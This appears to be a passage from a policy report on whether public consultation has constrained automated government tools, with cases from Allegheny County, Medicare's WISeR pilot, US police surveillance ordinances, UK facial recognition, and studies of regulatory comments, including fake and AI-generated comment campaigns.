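Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. In 2019 the county described it as the likelihood of a placement in foster care. A judge decides whether to place a child, and that decision may follow from harm but is not a measure of it. Someone who reads only the new description could easily think that the model detects abuse.

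### Scoring newborns

The ethics reviewers had approved a tool that scored families only after someone had reported concerns about a child. They argued several times that a report gives officials a reason to look at a family's data, and that officials would have no such reason if they scored every newborn. In September 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which scores the families of newborns unless they opt out.

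Hello Baby has a different purpose. It offers voluntary help, such as home visits and nappies, and gives the most intensive support to about 5% of families, or 650 a year. Its model estimates how likely a court is to remove the child before the age of three. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), about 20% of the newborns in the highest-risk group would have entered care. Roughly 520 of the 650 families would therefore never have lost a child. Such errors are fairly harmless if they lead to an offer of nappies, but they would be serious if child-protection staff learned of the scores.

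The county consulted more widely this time. It met families, particularly fathers, and also family court judges, the ACLU and the Urban League, a civil rights organisation. It also commissioned two reviews. *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019) included a section on function creep within the county and beyond it. One of the reviewers recommended a binding public pledge not to expand the system's purposes without a clear and accountable process.

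The county accepted this recommendation. It promised to use the model only for voluntary support, never to let child-welfare staff see the scores, and not to keep them. This is one of the few cases in which a consultation produced an explicit promise against capability creep. But the county wrote that it would provide the services "as described here and updated over time", and it can make those updates itself. The promise also appears in a list of frequently asked questions, so it is easier to drop than if it were a law.

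NCCPR argues that the hotline tool was approved on the basis of a limit that scoring newborns abandons. The county can reply that the hotline tool still scores only families whom someone has reported, and that the newborn model has a separate purpose and an opt-out. Both are right, and the weakness of approving one tool at a time is that approving the hotline tool did not commit the county to anything about newborns. The opt-out is also weaker than consent, since parents have two weeks to respond to a postcard that arrives shortly after a birth.

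Allegheny County does fairly well on the first two tests. It held meetings and an ethics review before launching the hotline tool, and the review influenced training, access and monitoring. No outside group had the power to stop the tool. The limits have partly lasted, in that supervisors can still override the score, but the model, its public description and possibly who sees the score have changed.

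### Medicare's AI pilot

In January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington State. It is due to run until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under WISeR, doctors providing certain services, such as skin substitutes or implanted nerve stimulators, must either request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

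Private companies use AI to help assess the requests, but only a clinician can refuse one. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care they judge inappropriate. A company therefore earns more when its reviewers refuse more requests, so the clinician's review is a weaker safeguard than a review by someone with no stake in the decision.

CMS announced the pilot in a Federal Register notice in July 2025. It did not publish a proposed rule or invite comments, although in 2019 it had used notice and comment to introduce prior approval for five types of hospital outpatient service. The pilot's legal basis is section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the agency's innovation centre test new ways of paying for care. The section requires the centre to consult clinical and analytical experts and to seek input from interested parties through open forums "or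 other mechanisms", but it does not require a comment period for each test.

Opponents would also find it harder to sue than the groups that challenged the airport scanners did, because Section 1115A bars courts from reviewing the agency's choice of models to test or the scope and duration of those models. The White House's exemption for AI pilots covers only those of limited scale and duration, so it would be a poor fit for a six-year test in six states.

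Critics took their objections to Congress instead. Doctors, hospitals and legislators warned that patients would wait longer for care and that the companies had a reason to refuse care. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny the pilot funding, and in November several members of the House introduced a bill to cancel it. The pilot began anyway. With a comment period, CMS would have had to answer the critics' argument about payment in writing before it signed up the companies, though the critics would still have had no veto.

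The risk that doctors would game the software cannot explain why CMS did not consult the public, because Medicare already publishes the criteria for covering these services. A doctor who rewrites a request to show that a patient meets them is following the rules. CMS could have kept the software confidential and still asked for comments on how it would pay the companies, how quickly they would have to reply and which error rates it would publish.

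WISeR fails the first test, and the second and third hardly apply because there was no formal consultation. The law does provide one later opportunity on the fourth. CMS may extend a successful pilot to more of the country only through rulemaking, which requires notice and comment. By then the public could examine actual refusal rates and appeals, evidence that Amsterdam's Participation Council never had. But the companies would have spent years building their systems, and patients in six states would already have lived with the results.

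## Has public approval kept police surveillance tools within their first purpose?

An outsider can't tell whether a tool has gone beyond its approved purpose without dated records of what officials told the public and what the tool does now. Welfare and health agencies rarely publish both. Police forces in some American cities have to, which makes policing the best place to look for capability creep. Policing is also a hard test for consultation, because a plate reader logs every car that passes, and data collected to find a stolen car can help with almost any other inquiry.

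Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, an undated page by a campaign group, counts 15 American towns, cities and counties with laws of this kind. About 15 million people live in them. The laws cover ordinary cameras, which only record, as well as automated decision tools such as plate readers, which in effect recommend a stop when they alert officers to a wanted car.

### One ordinance, step by step

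Oakland, California, adopted its surveillance ordinance in 2018 and amended it in 2021. The ordinance applies before any city department, including the police, acquires surveillance technology.

1. The department writes an impact report and a use policy. The report covers the technology's purpose, cost, likely effect on civil liberties and alternatives. The policy lists the permitted uses, who may see the data, how long the city keeps them and who else may have them.
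2. The Privacy Advisory Commission, an oversight board of nine volunteers, reviews both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the proposal.
3. The City Council votes. It may approve the technology only if it finds that residents would gain more from it than it costs them and that the proposal safeguards civil liberties, as *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* explains.
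4. Every year the department reports on how it used the technology, and the council can change or withdraw its approval.

In San Diego, city staff must hold community meetings in the neighbourhoods concerned before they submit the documents, according to *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (Wray, 2022). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives the main role to an open meeting where the council discusses the department's reports. New York's law is weaker. The city's police must report on their surveillance tools, but the council cannot veto them, according to The Appeal, a criminal justice news site.

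Most of these laws let the council refuse a tool, whereas in the consultations on bar exams, welfare scores and interest-rate models, the institution that wanted the tool also made the final decision. Oakland's ordinance also requires a department to return to the council before it uses an approved technology for a new purpose, in a new manner or in a new place.

That clause works only if somebody notices the change, which the annual reports are meant to make easier. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Sample Ordinance* (2017), a model for local lawmakers, says that reporting should let the council and the public verify that officials have kept to the safeguards. But the department writes the reports itself, and *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* describes an Oakland lawsuit alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine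 volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those requests.

### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego has such an ordinance because police began using a tool that the city had approved for another purpose. In 2016 the city approved new streetlights to save energy. They came equipped with cameras and other sensors, according to Gizmodo, a technology news site. Police began using the footage in 2018.

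No software had to change for the lights to gain a new user and a new purpose. Driver-licence photographs also gained both when police began to search them. According to the City of San Diego (2023), footage from the lights helped police investigate and solve more than 400 crimes, including 56 murders or attempted murders, 55 robberies or burglaries and 26 hit-and-runs. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved without the footage. The police also accessed the lights 35 times for evidence against people demonstrating after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, according to the community news blog OB Rag (2023).

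More than 30 organisations formed a coalition against secret use of San Diego's smart streetlights. In 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the city to switch off the sensors and cameras on about 3,200 of them. That November the council unanimously backed an ordinance on surveillance technology and another creating a Privacy Advisory Board (Wray, 2020, *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*).

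The ordinance did not get final approval until August 2022. The San Diego Reader, a local weekly, reported that more than 80 people spoke about it that June, most of them in favour of the ordinance and against any changes. The council still passed a contested amendment by five votes to four (Times of San Diego, 2022). The final version exempts city police officers who serve on federal task forces. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, blamed pressure from the police.

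The ordinance also gave the city a year to review the tools it already had. In 2023 the council extended this grace period by three years, to 2026. Cities Today, a magazine about city government, reported that no tool had completed the full process, and that without an extension the city would probably have had to pause some tools in daily use. These tools include body-worn cameras and gunshot detectors, so a strict deadline could also have harmed the public. But the extension meant that older tools, which are the most likely to be used beyond their first purpose, could go longest without review.

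### A second network, and the board's advice

In 2023 the San Diego police asked for cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. In June the city's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously advised the council to reject the plan. In its draft advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board acknowledged that the police were short of staff and needed to investigate crime, but objected that they had not supplied critical information that the ordinance requires.

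The council approved the system on 1 August, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In 2022 a grand jury, which in California also examines how local government works, had found that police use of the old lights raised no valid privacy concerns and had urged the city to restore them at once. Residents also knew this time that the cameras were for the police, so the council was making an open choice about policing. But it did not enforce the paperwork requirements. If a council approves a plan without the required information, the department has less reason to supply it next time, and nobody has a full description to compare with later use.

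In November 2023 the board reviewed the vendor contract. It warned that the terms did not stop vendors from sharing data and gave the city no access to its data once the contract ended.

The ordinance lets police skip approval in "exigent circumstances". In July 2024 they used this clause to place smart streetlights at 14 locations in the Hillcrest neighbourhood before the Pride festival, and they cited it again the same month. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) records both uses and notes that the board had not met since May. The clause makes sense when police learn of a threat to a festival at short notice, but Pride is scheduled months ahead, and the need for cameras at a large annual event is usually foreseeable.

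EFF, a digital rights group, advises lawmakers to write emergency exemptions narrowly so that "the exception will not swallow the rule". European Union law has a stricter emergency exemption for live facial recognition. Police may start using it without authorisation in a justified emergency, but must request authorisation within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, would like Britain to copy this rule.

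The board reviewed the plate readers again in November 2025 and recommended that the police stop using them unless they adopted dozens of new rules, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). A week later the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to set the advice aside, according to the local television station 10News. The full council renewed its approval on 9 December. Most public comments at the meeting opposed the readers, and many speakers feared that federal agents would obtain the data for immigration enforcement, according to Times of San Diego (2025). The ordinance calls for a yearly review, but the council had apparently not voted on the system since 2023.

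The advice still had some effect. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and Chief Scott Wahl told the meeting that the police had expanded audits, improved public reporting and tightened the rules on sharing data. The council agreed to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, after each annual review. Like the ethics reviewers in Allegheny County, the board influenced the conditions of use but not the decision to use the tool.

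San Diego's ordinance does not bind neighbouring cities. California's attorney general has sued nearby El Cajon over its willingness to share plate-reader data with federal law enforcement. A driver who lives in San Diego and works in El Cajon appears in both cities' records, but the ordinance protects only those held by San Diego.

### Seattle, San Francisco and New Orleans

Seattle's 2017 ordinance, like Oakland's, requires the council to approve each surveillance technology and any material change to how the city uses it. In October 2024 the council approved a pilot of police cameras in a few high-crime areas and a centre where staff could watch the footage live. The city's volunteer working group on surveillance had advised against it. The cameras began operating in May 2025. In September the council voted to extend them to more neighbourhoods, before outside researchers had finished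 evaluating the pilot.

The police hid nothing from the council, but the cameras were extended before the pilot's results were available, so the results could not inform that decision. Residents who had accepted a trial had expected to see them first. Supporters could answer that shootings continue while researchers collect data, and that an elected council is entitled to act on early impressions. That is a fair argument for extending the cameras, but it makes "pilot" a misleading name for the proposal that the public commented on in 2024.

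San Francisco loosened the approval procedure itself. Its 2019 ordinance required the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to approve a policy for each surveillance technology before use, and barred city departments from using facial recognition. After the ban, police asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them, none of which produced a match. In March 2024, about 54% of voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it.

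In passing Proposition E, voters approved a general rule and no particular tool, although a citywide vote is a far stronger form of public participation than a comment period. The measure's supporters argued that officers were spending too much time on procedure when the force was short of staff. Each new tool now fails the first of the four tests, because the police can use it for up to a year before residents can comment on its policy. By then the police will have a contract in place and arrests to point to, so the supervisors may find the tool harder to reject than if they had reviewed it before use.

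New Orleans's limits on police facial recognition failed because officers could use another organisation's tool. The city banned police from using the technology in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 so that officers investigating violent crimes could send a suspect's picture to a state centre, where trained examiners would check any match. The department had to report its use of facial recognition to the council. From early 2023, however, officers also received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit that runs a large network of cameras on private property. Its software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

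The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, by Project NOLA's count. None of those cases appeared in the department's annual reports to the council, so anyone who relied on the reports would have concluded that the 2022 limits were holding. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, shortly before the press revealed the arrangement. Council members then discussed changing the law to permit live facial recognition.

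A blog post from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, predicted this sort of problem. It argued that a sharp distinction between government and private surveillance would probably not hold up in practice, because officials use private tools in their work. An ordinance that covers what the police buy and operate also needs to cover what they receive from others.

### What studies of the ordinances can show

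Early studies were cautiously positive. S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat* (Community Control of Police Surveillance) found at least 25 localities with limits or oversight by January 2021, 15 of them with full ordinances. It reported that early compliance efforts seemed to give the public more insight into police tools, and cities more control over them. A review of 14 local laws published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also found the procedures promising. Its main criticism was that vendors use non-disclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny of their products. The San Diego Reader reported that Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's commission and advised the campaigners in San Diego, was alarmed that San Diego's council had only just learned of such agreements and had done nothing about them. He still thought the ordinance could work without requiring their disclosure.

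These studies were done too early to measure whether police came to use the tools beyond their first purpose, which takes years to appear. Nobody seems to have published a count, across all the ordinances, of how often councils refuse a tool, rewrite a use policy or review a software update. Evidence from individual cities partly shows whether public approval has limited how the tools are used.

- **Refusals.** They look rare, at least when the police press for a tool. San Diego's council approved the streetlight system twice against the board's advice, and Oakland's council approved a plate-reader contract in December 2025 that its commission had opposed. A low refusal rate is ambiguous, though, because a department may drop a proposal that it expects to lose, and the drop leaves no vote to count.
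- **Changes to use policies.** These are more common, and they are the main thing that oversight boards win. San Diego's police changed their auditing and data-sharing rules after the board's criticism.
- **Annual reports.** They exist, but their quality varies. San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) minutes urge the police to revise the annual report on plate readers so that it complies more fully with the ordinance and is more useful to the public. In New Orleans the reports omitted the alerts altogether.
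- **Software updates.** Seattle's rule on material changes and Oakland's on new manners of use could both cover an update, but the department decides in the first instance whether a change counts. That leaves a gap, since a vendor can add face matching or behaviour analysis to a camera that the council approved years earlier for simple recording.

Some opponents of police surveillance think the ordinances do harm, because a council vote makes a tool look legitimate when it would otherwise have remained a scandal. San Diego's experience partly supports this view. The city switched off its unapproved network in 2020, but by the end of 2025 it had a smaller one with plate readers, which the council had approved in two votes. However, the public learned of the first network only after police had started using it, and in a city without an ordinance, people might never learn of the next one.

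### Live facial recognition in the UK

British police had no ordinance to follow. They have tried out live facial recognition since 2015, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, held its national consultation on a legal framework ten years later.

The system scans the faces of people passing a camera, turns each into biometric data and compares it with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If it finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. If it finds no match, it deletes the data immediately.

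In the meantime, the limits came from the courts and from the police themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, whose rules did not say clearly enough who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a revised policy in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition in only three cases: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present.

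Shaun Thompson, a community worker, challenged the policy with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The High Court rejected the claim in April 2026, holding in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the policy constrains officers well enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of the technology, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. As in the cases on the Arkansas formula and the airport scanners, the court ruled on how officials had made the rules and left them to decide how widely to use the technology.

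### The consultation of 2025 and 2026

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It asked which technologies a law should cover, who should be able to use them and what safeguards they needed. The Home Office recorded 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

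It had better evidence on opinion from a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, and it sought out under-represented groups separately. Using both the survey and the written responses was sensible, because the survey measured what people thought and the responses supplied arguments and objections.

Big Brother Watch called the consultation necessary but long overdue, and said ministers should stop police use until it was over if they meant to take the public's views seriously. But ministers had just paid for a major expansion. The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks, by early May, but responded on 4 November, about six months late. Police use kept growing in the meantime.

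- In June the Metropolitan Police announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. They followed a pilot in Croydon, in south London, where officers mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).
- A trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, as Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported in September.
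- In October the immigration enforcement service set rules for its own use of live recognition, including how accurate it must be and who may be on a watchlist, according to McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.
- The same month brought news that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter on surveillance.

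The expansion continued after the government's response. By 20 November, 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld devices that check a person's face on the spot, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The three purposes in the force's 2024 policy apply to live cameras, so they do not by themselves limit how officers use these devices. Over a year, the technology had moved from vans to lampposts and then to handheld devices, and immigration enforcement had begun using it for a new purpose. The system in use when the government replied was larger than the one people had commented on in January.

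### The police case

The police argue that waiting also harms people. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, said in June 2026 that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). His force also has a tight budget, and a camera can check far more faces than an officer with a list of photographs.

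The Croydon pilot is the best evidence for this view. It ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the force reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are solid evidence. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, so police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people, and whether that is a good rate depends on how much a brief scan burdens the rest. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because without a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

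If the Home Office had suspended live recognition for the eleven months between opening the consultation and responding to it, some of those 173 people would probably have stayed free for longer. That is a strong reason not to switch off a working tool during a consultation, but a weaker reason to add new forms of it. The rail trial made half a million scans without an arrest, which suggests that police would have lost little by waiting for the response before they put cameras in stations.

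Public opinion doesn't settle the matter. The Home Office reported strong support for facial recognition and a desire for stronger safeguards. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported polling in which a majority of Londoners raised concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. Many people probably support the technology and also have concerns about it.

### What the government promised

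The government intends to legislate on the use of biometrics by police and other public bodies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will set out specific powers and obligations and create an independent oversight body. In extreme cases, this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would also have to follow a statutory code of practice, and the technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

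Testing suits a change of matching algorithm better than public consultation does. The public has little to say about which algorithm a police force uses, but it has a strong interest in somebody checking error rates at every change. The Home Office has had a new algorithm tested for searches of recorded images, and forces can start using it in 2027.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who already monitors police use of such tools, welcomed the plan. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open, including how officials will judge necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a given use is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. Oakland's nine volunteers show why the question about resources matters. Webster expects facial recognition to become part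 of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add technologies to the law later.

On the four tests, the consultation came a decade late and has so far changed the planned law but not the tool. It could not have stopped the technology, because the government was paying to triple the number of camera vans. Nobody can yet say whether the limits will last, because Parliament has not passed them.

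The government says the law will allow live recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area, which is true of central London on any day. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, was more specific when she said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. If the law listed the offences serious enough to put someone on a watchlist, outsiders could check whether police were keeping to that kind of limit. Legislators would also have to decide who else could be listed. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, so one question would be whether police should be able to stop people like the other 79.

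## Who answers consultations, and does anyone act on the answers?

Few of the institutions described so far published enough for an outsider to tell whether a particular comment changed anything. This is easier to check in American rulemaking, because federal agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Researchers have compared these documents for decades.

### Who comments on ordinary rules

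Businesses dominate the comments in the older studies. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

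Rules also tend to reflect the views of wealthier organisations. In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Carpenter, Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) studied more than 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Among some 6,000 organisations, the wealthier ones took part more often and had more success in shifting the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a similar study of 65,000 letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The views of well-resourced organisations tended to appear in the commission's proposals as well as in its final rules. Officials may have heard from these organisations before the comment period opened, or may have already agreed with them.

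Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, explains why businesses take part in consultations. A rule's benefits are usually spread thinly over the whole public while its costs fall on a few industries, so those industries have good reason to read the proposal and hire experts to answer it. Officials also pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. Yackee cautions that influence is not the same as capture. In a study of 36 transport rules, businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules but did not dominate.

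### How often comments change a rule

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record so far, with 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. It uses language models to split the comments into separate claims and match each claim to the provision it discussed. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When agencies modified a provision, they used wording from about 11% of the comments on it in the rule. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%.

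Those last two figures leave out comments on any provision that the agency kept or deleted. The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to a reply. If near-identical letters count as one, the share rises to between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency. People checked a sample of the cases in which the software had detected borrowed wording and confirmed 80% of them.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, broke Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or an exemption, and looked for comments on each one. Their sample covered 36 rulemakings and 70,075 comments. Comments addressed only 684 (5.6%) of the 12,243 obligations the EPA proposed.

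The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance. The agency was also no more likely to revise obligations that somebody had opposed (62%) than those that somebody had supported (68%).

The agency therefore rewrote about half of the obligations that hardly anybody had mentioned. Rules also change because officials have second thoughts, the White House asks for changes, or somebody threatens to sue. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. The data do not show why the others changed or disappeared, and the figure depends heavily on method. Spangher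 and colleagues, who matched provisions by meaning, put survival at 57%. The second of the four tests therefore requires a reason for the change as well as the change itself.

The type of request also matters. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that requests to clarify the language led to changes more than half the time, and requests to change the policy did so much less often. Agencies answered legal objections at length but rarely changed the policy because of them. Letter-writing campaigns were the least successful. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* covers about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns did not produce substantive changes.

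### Do these findings apply to automated tools?

They apply best where a tool burdens a small, organised group. Banks had the same reasons to comment on the Federal Reserve's stress test models as a chemical company has to comment on a pollution rule. The lawyers who changed the Federal Court of Canada's notice on AI were in a similar position.

A welfare score reverses the pattern because its costs fall on claimants, who are scattered and may not know they have been scored, while the software company and the department that wants the tool are organised and well informed. The business bias in rulemaking would then favour the supplier, which would have much of its influence during purchasing, before any consultation opens. Claimants' representatives are also likely to make moral arguments, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, and officials tend to discount these.

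Commenters probably succeed less often with most AI tools than they do in rulemaking. An American agency that ignores a significant comment on a rule risks losing in court, whereas a police force or exam regulator that consults voluntarily usually faces a weaker check. Commenters can also redraft the sentences of a rule but not the weights of a model. Their comments more often change the conditions of a tool's use than the tool itself, as in Allegheny County and San Diego.

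### Selected panels

A panel avoids some of these problems because the organisers choose who takes part. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public as the Citizens' Biometrics Council. In a series of workshops, they heard from experts and discussed face recognition and related technologies. Their recommendations, published in 2021, called for fuller legislation, an independent body with authority to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use.

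The Home Office's plan of November 2026 contains a version of all three. The panel probably deserves little credit for this, because the Court of Appeal had already found gaps in the police's rules in 2020 and others had asked for similar reforms. No public body had commissioned the panel, so none owed it a reply. Police use grew considerably in the five years between the recommendations and the plan.

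The panel's advice was nevertheless specific enough to check against the plan. An open call rarely produces agreed recommendations, because respondents never have to reconcile their views. It is better at finding the one engineer or claimant who knows about a fault. A panel of fifty will include only a few people from any group the software tends to misidentify, so a panel on a particular tool would need to hear from those groups separately.

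### Does taking part lend approval?

Critics argue that consultation can make it look as if the public agreed to a decision that had already been made. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and three co-authors caution against "participation-washing" and against involving communities in ways that exploit them. Fan and Yao summarise this as a warning about institutions that invoke participation without giving up any power. They also cite Eric Corbett, Remi Denton and Sheena Erete, who found that participatory AI projects tended to consult people rather than share decisions with them.

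One reply is that some institutions should not share decision-making with the people they consult. Judges need to protect their independence, and city councils are accountable to voters, while workshop participants are not. This argument supports consulting people without letting them share in the decision, but it doesn't justify consulting them after the contract is signed.

Even a weak procedure can give opponents something to use later, as the defective notice in Arkansas did. Yackee's review describes how American judges came to expect agencies to explain their decisions and answer comments, which gives commenters some leverage even when officials don't want to listen. But the record of those answers also helps the agency if it shows that everyone got a polite reply.

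Refusing to take part also has drawbacks. Amsterdam chose its measure of fairness after the Participation Council had stopped taking part. Opponents of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool kept testifying, and the commission dropped arrests from the formula.

On balance, the critics are right about consultations that cannot change the institution's decision. People can check for this before accepting an invitation by asking what result would lead the institution to drop the tool. An institution that has no answer is probably looking for approval.

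### Comments from people who never wrote them

In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

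About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies funded to support the repeal. Another 7.7 million, opposing the repeal, apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to collect supporters. Three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

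The fakes probably had little effect on the FCC's reasoning. The political scientist Cassandra Handan-Nader traced about 1,200 links between particular comments and the agency's replies, a tiny number compared with the 22 million comments. But the fakes distorted the public's impression of where opinion lay, and they still distort comment totals. The FCC accounts for 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments that Spangher and colleagues collected.

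AI makes such campaigns cheaper. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for about 17 million people in southern California, considered rules to phase out gas appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments against them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

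Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it, according to a campaigners' statement in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). In March, CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers had asked the attorney general to investigate.

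Three denials in a small sample show that some of the messages were false, but not how many, and nobody can be sure that the emails changed a vote. Even so, the case is more worrying than the FCC's. Officials who read comments for arguments can treat 20,000 similar emails as one, but board members who read them as a sign of public feeling can't, and with a two-vote margin a small misjudgment could change the result. An institution that reports what percentage of respondents supported its tool is vulnerable in the same way.

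There is nothing wrong with using a chatbot to write an honest comment, but the comment may lose its most useful part. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on real proposals and compared the models' claims with those people had made.

| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
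| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The models' claims matched those of government and industry commenters most often and, in most cases, those of labour unions least often. Telling a model to write as a union did little to improve the match. The models were GPT-5 and older ones, so current models may do better. But a model has no information about what happened to a claimant whose benefit stopped unless the claimant provides it, and agencies need that information about a tool most.

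### When AI reads the answers

Officials have started using AI to read the responses. At least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The UK government has built its own tool, Consult, which suggests themes from the free-text answers to each question and assigns every answer to one or more of them. The attraction is lower cost, since the government runs about 500 consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on processing them, according to the UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

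The evaluations of Consult use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the tool attaches ten themes to a batch of answers, and a reviewer accepts eight and adds three it missed, precision is 8 out of 10 and recall is 8 out of 11. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.76.

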